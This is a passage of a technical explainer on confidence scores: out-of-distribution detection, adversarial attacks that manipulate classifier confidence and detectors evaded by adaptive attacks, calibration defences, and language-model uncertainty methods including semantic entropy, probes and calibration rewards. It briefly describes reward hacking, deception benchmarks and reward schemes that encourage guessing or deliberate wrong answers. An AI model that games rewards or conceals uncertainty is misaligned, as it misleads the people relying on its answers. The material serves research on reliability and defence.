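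Adding a distance score to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) usually helps little, because most distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the MSP already reflects. Shin and Kim found that comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP.

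Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the features' main directions of variation before measuring distance. It needs no retraining and has four steps:

1. Take the features of all correctly classified training images, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and discard them. For the vision transformer, this leaves a residual of 256 numbers.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
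3. Convert this distance and the MSP into ranks between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified held-out images. A low rank is a warning.
4. Combine the two ranks as w × log(MSP rank) + (1 − w) × log(residual rank), with the weight w chosen on ordinary held-out images.

For example, if w is 0.9, an image with an MSP rank of 0.60 and a residual rank of 0.01 scores −0.92. An image with an MSP rank of 0.45 and a residual rank of 0.60 scores −0.77, so it is rated as more reliable even though the network is less confident about it.

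Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted datasets each, making 385 comparisons. CANARY's AUROC matched or beat the MSP's in 379 of them and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. CANARY also matched or beat the MSP in 382 comparisons by AURC, corrected for the network's accuracy. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
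|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

CANARY's gains are consistent but small. They were largest where the MSP was weakest, so developers can estimate the likely benefit from the MSP's AUROC on ordinary held-out images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 differed only in their final training, and the gain was 0.0008 for the one with the better MSP and 0.0042 for the other.

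For each network, 75 of the 77 datasets contained artificial corruptions. The gains were larger on the other two, one of difficult natural photographs and one of drawings and other renditions. On CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 136 of 150 comparisons and lost by very little in the rest, but another distance-based score had a higher average AUROC. The averages cover predictions at all confidence levels, so they do not show what share of the most confident errors CANARY would catch.

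All of these shifted images belonged to known classes, so the study does not show how CANARY handles new classes. Shin and Kim also describe a kind of error that CANARY cannot detect. If a shifted image of a cat has exactly the features of a typical dog, the MSP is high and the residual is normal for a dog, so neither score indicates an error.

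## Inputs altered to mislead the model

Images whose features match those of a typical member of the wrong class may rarely occur by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

A label attack alters an input slightly so that the network predicts a wrong class. A confidence attack changes only the network's confidence, not the predicted class, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker might lower a network's confidence in its tumour diagnoses to burden doctors with needless reviews, or raise a crowd-counting system's confidence so that the police rely on counts made in bad light.

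### Why scores based on the output fail

Suppose a two-class network classifies a photograph of a dog, and the dog logit is 2 higher than the cat logit, which gives a confidence of 0.88. A label attack changes the pixels in small steps, and each step shifts the margin by 0.5 towards cat. After five steps, the cat logit is 0.5 higher and the network predicts cat with a confidence of 0.62. If the attack stops there, the low maximum softmax probability (MSP) can serve as a warning. After 20 steps, the cat logit is 8 higher and the confidence is 0.9997, which is above the network's original confidence in the right answer.

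Other scores computed from the logits have the same weakness. If an attack gives the dog photograph the same logits as an ordinary cat photograph, the logit margin, the entropy and any recalibrated probability will be the same for both. A detector then needs other information, such as the network's internal activations or its output for filtered copies of the image.

### MACS

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) propose Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS) in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. The score is based on comparing activations across many layers with a typical pattern for the predicted class. The method works on a trained network and needs no examples of attacks.

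Developers compress the activations at each chosen layer to a short list of numbers. They sort the training images into clusters by these numbers and record how common each class is in each cluster. They can then estimate a new image's class separately at each layer. If an image belongs 70% to a cluster in which 80% of the training images are cats, and 30% to one in which 20% are cats, the estimated probability of cat at that layer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

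The estimates from all the chosen layers form a map of how the evidence for each class develops through the network. Developers average the maps of training images that the network classified correctly and confidently, which gives a typical map for each class. The MACS score is the cosine similarity between a new image's map and the typical map of its predicted class, and it equals 1 when the two have the same proportions. In this invented example with two classes and three layers, the numbers are each layer's estimate for cat, and the rest goes to dog:

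| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | MACS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical map for cat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Ordinary cat photograph | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Attacked dog photograph | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.884 |

The last layer gives the same estimate for both photographs, but the earlier layers still associate the attacked one with dogs.

### The same scores on errors, unfamiliar images and attacks

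Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on a vision transformer with 87% accuracy and a convolutional network, VGG16, with 77% accuracy, both trained on CIFAR-100. They used four standard label attacks. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, as configured here, leave the wrong class only slightly ahead. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent push the network to high confidence in the wrong class. The tests included only attacked images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it.

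One competing detector, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colour levels in an image, smooths it and removes noise, then measures how much the network's output changes. Another, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, needs examples of bad inputs to learn how much weight to give each layer. The table gives the AUROCs for the vision transformer.

| Inputs to detect | MSP | MACS | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis, fitted to the same kind of input | Mahalanobis, fitted to other kinds |
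|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.56 | – |
| OOD: house numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| OOD: photographs of places | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

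The MSP was a better score than MACS for ordinary errors. It also did well against attacks that end in low confidence, but it was close to chance against attacks that end in high confidence, where MACS still worked. The two scores showed a similar pattern on VGG16, but feature squeezing beat MACS on three of the four attacks there, so the choice of detector depends on the network. Feature squeezing also added about 180 to 290 times the network's own running time, compared with one to three times for MACS.

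The Mahalanobis detector shows the risk of fitting a detector to particular examples. When Capelli and colleagues fitted it to photographs of places, it detected other photographs of places with an AUROC of 0.99. When they fitted it to house numbers instead, the AUROC fell to 0.03, meaning the detector rated almost every place photograph as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 images. A simpler version that uses only the final layer and requires no such fitting reached 0.97. On VGG16, however, the detector fitted to house numbers still reached 0.99. The detector's inventors designed it for convolutional networks, and Capelli and colleagues adapted it to the transformer.

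A user does not know in advance whether the next input will be ordinary, unfamiliar or attacked, so Capelli and colleagues also set one threshold for each score, at the level that accepts 95% of correct predictions on ordinary images, and applied it to all inputs. For the transformer, MACS then accepted 55% of errors on ordinary images and 53% of images attacked by projected gradient descent. The MSP accepted 57% and 71%, and feature squeezing 75% and 48%. Averaged over 11 kinds of corrupted, unfamiliar and attacked images, MACS did best but still accepted 53% of the inputs it was supposed to reject, compared with 57% for feature squeezing and 60% for the MSP.

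None of the four attacks was designed to evade a detector. They may also have been fairly mild. In Kalita and Singh's tests, which used other networks and data, the MSP performed far worse than chance against projected gradient descent with the same limit on pixel changes.

### Attacks on confidence alone

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a network's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in wrong ones, without changing any predicted class. In one of the paper's examples, a network labels both a picture of a tank and a picture of binoculars as "tank", and after the attack it is more confident in the label for the binoculars than in the label for the tank.

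The attack needs smaller changes than a label attack because it only has to alter how the predictions rank by confidence, not the class predicted for any image. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on ImageNet. When the attacker had full access to a network called EfficientNet-B0 and could change each colour value by at most about one step out of 255, the network's accuracy stayed at 77.7%, but almost all of its most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rose from 0.069 to 0.553. This is close to the worst possible value for a network with this accuracy, about 0.558, which would result if every error ranked above every correct prediction.

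An attacker can also do harm without access to the network's parameters. Galil and El-Yaniv developed the changes on other networks and used only the target network's predicted labels. This raised the AURC of a ResNet-50 from 0.070 to 0.457. An ensemble of five such networks did somewhat better, at 0.381 under a similar attack. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline difficult inputs, and raised the error rate of its accepted predictions from 0.7% to 8.3%. The attack requires the true label of each image, or a good guess at it, but an attacker who wants only to make a lender's model confident in every loan approval does not need the true labels.

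*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares the damage to calibration from attacks that lower all confidences, raise them all, set them at random, or lower them for right predictions and raise them for wrong ones. The last kind is the most harmful in theory. With K classes, it could at worst give every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every right prediction a confidence of 1/K, resulting in an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1 − accuracy/K.

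| Attack | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Raise all confidences | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| Lower all confidences | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| Random confidences | 0.558 | 0.549 |
| Lower for right, raise for wrong | 0.606 | 0.616 |

These figures are for CIFAR-100, where the ResNet-50 was right 88% of the time and the transformer 94%, both before and after the attacks. Raising all confidences did little damage because the networks were usually right, and it improved the calibration of the transformer, which had been underconfident.

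Confidence attacks are also harder to detect than label attacks. A Mahalanobis detector recognized images from one label attack on the ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.998. When Obadinma and colleagues adapted that attack to target confidence, the AUROC was 0.894 for the most harmful kind and 0.781 for the kind that raises all confidences.

### Defences

Temperature scaling does not help, because developers fit the temperature to ordinary images. With temperature scaling, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.643 under the most harmful attack. Obadinma and colleagues proposed a correction that moves low confidences into a narrow, high range, assuming that an accurate network should rarely have low confidence. This reduced the ECE under attack to 0.218. But if the correction preserves the order of the confidences, it cannot repair the ranking.

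The usual defence against label attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Studies disagree about how well it protects confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv report that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) found a partial benefit for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The worst attack raised the network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% after ordinary training, but only from 9.0% to 13.5% after adversarial training. Obadinma and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 under attack to 0.431 but lowered accuracy from 88% to 79%.

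Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer an explanation for the benefit. For a two-class task, they show that adversarial training leads to

stated probability = z − β(2z − 1)

where z is the true probability of a class and β is how far an attack can move the network's output. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network states 0.74. It is therefore underconfident, and an attacker has to move its output further to make it overconfident. Lowering its confidence is also harder, because confidence is lowest at the boundary between classes and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

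Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks, and 21 of them were underconfident before any attack. After an attack designed to raise confidence, only nine were overconfident. Underconfidence protects against this kind of attack, but it makes confidence less accurate on ordinary images. One network was right 92% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 60%. Fitting a temperature below 1 would raise the confidence, but it would also magnify every change an attack makes to the logits.

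The ranking of predictions was still vulnerable to attack. Ledda and colleagues tested six of the networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, on objects from ten unknown classes, and used attacks to raise the networks' confidence about these objects. Before the attack, the entropy of the output distinguished unknown from known objects with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 for five networks and 0.348 for the sixth. Adversarial training limits how much an attack can change confidence, which keeps the calibration error down, but small changes in opposite directions are enough to reverse the order of two predictions. This may help explain why the studies disagree.

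### Certified bounds on calibration error

Emde and colleagues calculate how bad calibration could become under any attack up to a certain size, whereas tests measure only the effects of particular attacks. They start from randomized smoothing, which runs many noisy copies of an image through a network and combines the results. If the total change to an image stays within a given limit, this method can guarantee that the predicted class will stay the same and that the confidence will stay between a lower and an upper bound.

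The worst possible Brier score follows directly. The attacker would give every right prediction its lower bound and every wrong prediction its upper bound:

worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for right predictions and u² for wrong ones

Suppose a network makes ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and eight of them are right. If an attack can move each confidence only between 0.7 and 0.9, the Brier score is 0.16 without an attack and at most 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234 under attack.

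The ECE is harder to bound because it depends on which predictions share a bin. If all ten predictions share one bin, the confidences that give the worst Brier score average 0.74, so the ECE is only 0.06 because the accuracy is 0.8. Moving every confidence to 0.7 would raise the ECE to 0.10. But if 0.7 and 0.9 are in different bins, the first set of confidences gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically. A search can miss the true maximum, so their ECE figure estimates the worst case, whereas the Brier bound is exact.

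These certificates measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 0.2 is slightly less than changing every value by one step out of 255. When the limit rose from 0.05 to 1.0, the share of images on which the networks that Emde and colleagues compared were certifiably correct fell from 83–86% to 35–38%. With adversarial training, the worst-case ECE rose from about 11% to 56%. Training on images altered to damage calibration reduced the worst-case ECE at the 1.0 limit to 47%, but similar training on ImageNet brought only marginal gains. The bounds exclude every image whose predicted class the method cannot certify, so they do not cover the predictions that are easiest to change.

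### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A standard label attack is not designed to avoid a detector. A high AUROC against it shows that the attack happens to leave traces, and an attacker who knows what the detector measures can try to remove them.

Ledda and colleagues (2023) describe a detector that used Monte Carlo dropout to flag images for which the network's outputs varied too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 96% of attacked images with a false alarm rate of 1%. Other researchers then designed an attack that also reduced this variation, and it evaded the detector 98% of the time. The attack required unusually large changes to the images, because the outputs vary more as an image moves into the wrong class and become consistent only once it is well inside. The detector therefore still made attacks easier for a person to notice. An attacker who wants only high confidence and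 doesn't need to change the predicted class does not face this obstacle.

In the MACS study, Capelli and colleagues note that attackers can design attacks to evade feature squeezing and similar filters, but they did not test such an attack on MACS itself. Its AUROC of 0.87 against projected gradient descent may therefore be too optimistic for an attacker who knows the method. Matching a typical pattern across 25 layers should be harder than producing a confident output, but we would need a test to know how much harder. The consistency score detected attacked images less well once the attack also aimed for stable predictions. RED's test on adversarial samples used invented outputs instead of real attacks.

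Even a test designed for a particular defence can give false reassurance. Most attacks use gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. If a network's gradients give little useful guidance, these attacks fail, although another kind might succeed. In the 2024 comparison by Ledda and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network whose uncertainty changed least under attack had such gradients, and they marked its results as unreliable. They suggest testing it with image changes developed on other networks.

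### Calibration when labels arrive later

A system can stay calibrated against an adversary when it makes a long sequence of forecasts and learns the true outcome after each one. A hospital, for example, might estimate each patient's risk of a disease and later learn the diagnosis. In this setting, studied by Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, the adversary may choose both the inputs and the outcomes, and new cases need not resemble old ones.

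The forecasts must be partly random. If an adversary could predict every forecast, it could prevent the event whenever the forecast was above 0.5 and make it happen otherwise. Every group of equal forecasts would then be wrong by at least 0.5. With random forecasts, the adversary has to choose the outcome without knowing the exact forecast.

The method relies on the squared error. Suppose the system has forecast 0.6 on 100 occasions and the event happened on 40 of them. The average squared error is 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28. Replacing those forecasts with 0.4 would have reduced it to 0.24. Known algorithms keep the average gain from any such replacement close to zero in the long run, whatever the adversary does. When no replacement would help, each forecast is close to the observed frequency, so the forecasts are calibrated.

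A constant forecast can be calibrated, so calibration alone would not make the forecasts useful. Kuleshov and Ermon therefore start with the forecasts of an existing model, divide them into intervals, and run a separate calibration algorithm in each. They prove that the new forecasts become calibrated to within a chosen tolerance and are, on average, almost as accurate as the originals by measures such as the squared error. In one simulation, the original model forecast 0.7 before every event and 0.3 before every non-event. After about 300 observations, the new forecasts had low calibration error and still differed between events and non-events. When an adversary chose the outcomes and the original forecasts were random noise, the new forecasts were calibrated but not very accurate.

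The guarantee requires true labels, which many deployed systems receive late or never. It also applies to frequencies over a long sequence of forecasts, not to individual ones. If the guarantee allows 10% of forecasts with a stated probability of 0.9 to be wrong, an adversary can choose which ones, including those where an error does the most harm.

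## Answers from language models

The scores described so far apply to models that choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text instead, and can word the same answer in many ways. Asked who wrote the novel *Middlemarch*, a model might correctly reply "George Eliot", "It was George Eliot" or "Mary Ann Evans", the author's real name. A score for one of these replies could describe how likely the model was to use those words, how likely it was to name that author in any wording, or how likely the answer is to be true, and these three numbers can differ widely.

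### The probability of a wording

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording.

The probability a language model assigns to an answer's text is the probability of that exact wording, which can be much lower than the probability it assigns to the meaning. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to "George Eliot", 0.3 to "It was George Eliot", 0.2 to "Mary Ann Evans" and 0.1 to "Jane Austen". The first three answers name the same author, so the model gives her 0.9, although no single wording has a probability above 0.4. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the meaning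 with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

Length also distorts an answer's probability. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.77 and one of 20 tokens has 0.36. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this penalty. The average can still rank answers, but it is no longer the probability of any event, so it is a reliability indicator.

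Even the 0.9 for George Eliot measures only how often the model would name her. A model that has learned a common misconception may also give that wrong answer a probability of 0.9. Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. The letter's probability works like the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an image classifier, and developers can check its calibration by comparing it with the share of answers that are right.

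*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes a way to estimate a model's confidence in an open-ended answer. The model first writes an answer. The researchers then show it that answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token for "true". This number refers to whether the answer is correct, but only labelled examples can show whether it is calibrated.

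Some companies do not release their models' token probabilities. Developers can instead use a second, open model to score the text, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's because the two models have learned different things.

### Confidence stated in words

A model can also write its confidence next to its answer, for example "90%". This number is stated as a probability that the answer is right, and users can read it without access to the model's probabilities. But the model generates the digits in the same way as any other text, so answers marked "90%" will not necessarily be right nine times in ten unless training has linked stated confidence to accuracy.

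Stated confidence can also be a poor indicator of which answers are correct. A model that writes "95%" after nearly every answer can be calibrated, like the earlier network that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.8, but its stated confidence hardly helps users choose between answers.

### Semantic entropy

Developers can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, instead of asking it for a number. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy (Farquhar et al., 2024), which involves sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups.

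To group the answers, developers typically use a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Suppose ten answers to the *Middlemarch* question fall into three groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability of a meaning is simply its share of the answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
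| George Eliot | 7 | 0.7 | 0.360 |
| Jane Austen | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Charlotte Brontë | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if each named a different author. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would also give 3.32 bits, even though seven of them name the same person.

The separate model can group answers incorrectly. If two of the seven answers give George Eliot's real name, Mary Ann Evans, and the separate model treats her as a different person, the groups have 5, 2, 2 and 1 answers. The entropy rises to 1.76 bits even though the language model has not changed.

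Semantic entropy is an indicator, since 1.16 bits is not a probability that the answer is right. The share of answers that agree, here 0.7, is also an indicator, but it is easier to mistake for that probability. It estimates how often the model would name George Eliot, with a standard error of about 0.14 for ten samples. Both scores depend entirely on the model's own output, a limit that *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out for semantic entropy. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the agreement is 1 and the entropy is 0. The method therefore detects confabulations, which are made-up answers that vary from one attempt to the next, better than it detects errors the model has learned.

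Long answers contain many claims, some right and some wrong, so whole answers rarely mean the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* adapts the method by sorting 25 sampled texts by whether they support a single claim, contradict it or do neither. If 20 support the claim and 5 contradict it, the entropy is 0.72 bits. But the entropy is 0 whether all 25 support the claim or all contradict it, so developers using this version should also check which group is largest.

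The main drawback of semantic entropy is the amount of computation it takes, since each question needs several answers and many comparisons between them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

### Probes that predict correctness

A probe avoids repeated sampling by reading the model's internal activations. It is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Developers train it on questions for which they know whether the model answered correctly. ConfidNet uses a similar method for image classifiers.

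Before a model writes anything, a probe can predict whether the model's answer will be correct. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to do this using activations recorded just after models had read a question. The models came from three families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

High accuracy in such a test does not prove that the probe detects the model's knowledge. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a similar probe for 444 programming tasks, where a solution counted as correct if it passed the task's tests. The length of the task description alone predicted success better than chance, so a probe could have scored well by detecting length. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line between length and each of the 2,560 activations, subtracted the part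 that length explained, and trained the probe on the rest. This removes only the linear effect of length, and other signs of an easy task could remain.

Developers often train probes to output probabilities, but a low Brier score does not by itself show that those probabilities are informative. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) tests a probe on models that can ask a teacher questions while solving a problem. The probe's Brier score was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. A constant forecast that matches the accuracy rate scores 0.16 when 80% of answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are. The larger model's lower score could therefore come from more correct answers rather than a better probe.

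### New subjects

Developers rarely have labelled questions on every subject that users might ask about, so it matters whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on general trivia also predicted whether models would correctly answer varied sets of other factual questions, and they did this better than the models' stated confidence. They performed much worse on questions that require mathematical reasoning. A direction in the activations that indicates whether the model can recall a fact may be a poor indicator of whether it will make a mistake in a calculation.

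In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained to predict whether they would answer a question correctly could partly do so on new tasks, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated. This is a reason to treat a probe's output on a new subject as only an indicator of reliability until labelled examples from that subject show that it is calibrated.

Another option is to train the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Training requires sampled answers but no correctness labels, and the trained probe needs only a single run of the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that such probes worked better on unfamiliar data than probes trained to predict correctness. Like semantic entropy itself, however, they can miss errors that the model repeats consistently, because those errors also have low entropy during training.

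### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The loss at this stage is the negative log-likelihood of the next token, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. This training therefore favors calibration, at least in predicting text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and this post-training has different objectives. Reviewing earlier work, *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as partly calibrated on their answers, and less so after training on human preferences.

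Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers can also damage calibration. A right answer usually scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive to guess a key limitation of the method.

The same reward also distorts token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that gives answers in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always answers A gets 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. If it reached 1, ten sampled answers would all agree and the semantic entropy would be 0, even though the model had learned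 nothing new about the question.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that honest confidence pays. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question and then writes both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

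reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence q. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6, 0.27 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating 1. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

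Some penalties for miscalibration lack this second property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why RLCR does not use one of them, the negative log-likelihood, which also rewards honest confidence but has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Under RLCR, an answer with honest confidence never has a negative average reward, so the model gains nothing from deliberate errors.

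Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it both on the kinds of question in the training data and on other kinds. Stated confidence can therefore stay calibrated on new kinds of question when training rewards calibration. They also improved accuracy by weighting answers by stated confidence when combining several attempts at a question.

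The method works poorly if the model starts with a narrow range of stated confidence values. Training can only learn from values that the model produces (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). If the model writes 0.95 in every response to a difficult question, right responses earn 0.9975 and wrong ones earn −0.9025, so training favours right answers. But because the model never writes 0.5, it gets no signal that a lower value would have reduced the penalty for wrong answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes a related reward that also takes account of the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

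### A model trained for calibrated decisions

Some models return only probabilities instead of text. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, takes some material and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe describes Jev's training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the details.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open reimplementation. The model samples one of the possible answers from its own probabilities and receives a reward of c − p, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability the model gave that answer. An answer given a probability of 0.8 therefore receives 0.2 if right and −0.8 if wrong. If such answers are right 80% of the time, the average reward is 0, so on average training doesn't change the probability. If they are right only 60% of the time,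 the average reward is −0.2 and training lowers the probability. The average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score, so this method can minimize the Brier score when developers can check only the answer the model chose.

Guo, Deng and colleagues tested Jev as a judge of other models' behaviour. They collected 7,193 cases from 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task). For most benchmarks, they asked Jev whether the failure had occurred, counted a probability of at least 0.5 as "yes", and used the probability's distance from 0.5 as Jev's confidence. They measured how well this confidence separated Jev's right decisions from its wrong ones.

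| Kind of failure | AUROC for Jev's own errors |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.878 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with harmful requests) | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

For social bias, Jev's confidence was worse than chance at identifying correct decisions, and none of the most confident tenth of its decisions was right. The researchers attribute this to their general question, which did not describe what the labels measured. The labels recorded whether a model's outputs for two people of different gender or race differed in a way that fits a stereotype. About 90% of the cases counted as biased, while Jev's average probability of bias was 0.35. If Jev gives one biased case a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, its wrong decision on the second is more confident than its right decision on the first, because 0.1 is farther from the threshold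 of 0.5.

The 0.355 figure is weak evidence about social bias in general. It comes from only about 200 cases, labelled by another language model, and the researchers did not check the labels against human judgements. But it does show that confidence can mislead when a model answers a different question from the one its user cares about.

Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 over all benchmarks together but 0.168 within a typical benchmark, where perfectly calibrated probabilities would produce 0.074 because there were so few cases. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the combined figure. A company that uses Jev for one task would face the larger error. Jev's confidence was still useful for ranking its decisions, since keeping only the more confident half raised the median accuracy from 79% to 93%.

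For questions with more than two possible answers, Jev also returns a number labelled "confidence". Guo, Deng and colleagues found that this number is only the top probability, rescaled. For K possible answers, it equals (K × top probability − 1)/(K − 1). With three answers and a top probability of 0.6, the "confidence" is 0.4. Even if the probability of 0.6 were perfectly calibrated, a user who read the "confidence" as the chance of being right would underestimate that chance.

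A test can also find faults in such a model without labels. In its index for decision models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes a test that changes the order or wording of the possible answers, or negates the question, and checks whether the decision stays the same.

### How often leading models guess

A language model can give an unqualified answer even when its uncertainty is high. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 30/40, or 75%, although only a third of its 90 answers are wrong.

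The rate varied widely among leading models in late 2026. At the start of November, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. A model with more factual knowledge is therefore not necessarily more likely to indicate when it lacks an answer.

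A low rate is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong, or about 69% of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. In selective classification terms, ignoring partial answers, Fable 5.1 had a coverage of about 90% with an error rate of 24%, while Carbon had a coverage of about 63% with an error rate of 7%.

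Developers can make models guess less without making them less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones.

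## Combining the two in practice

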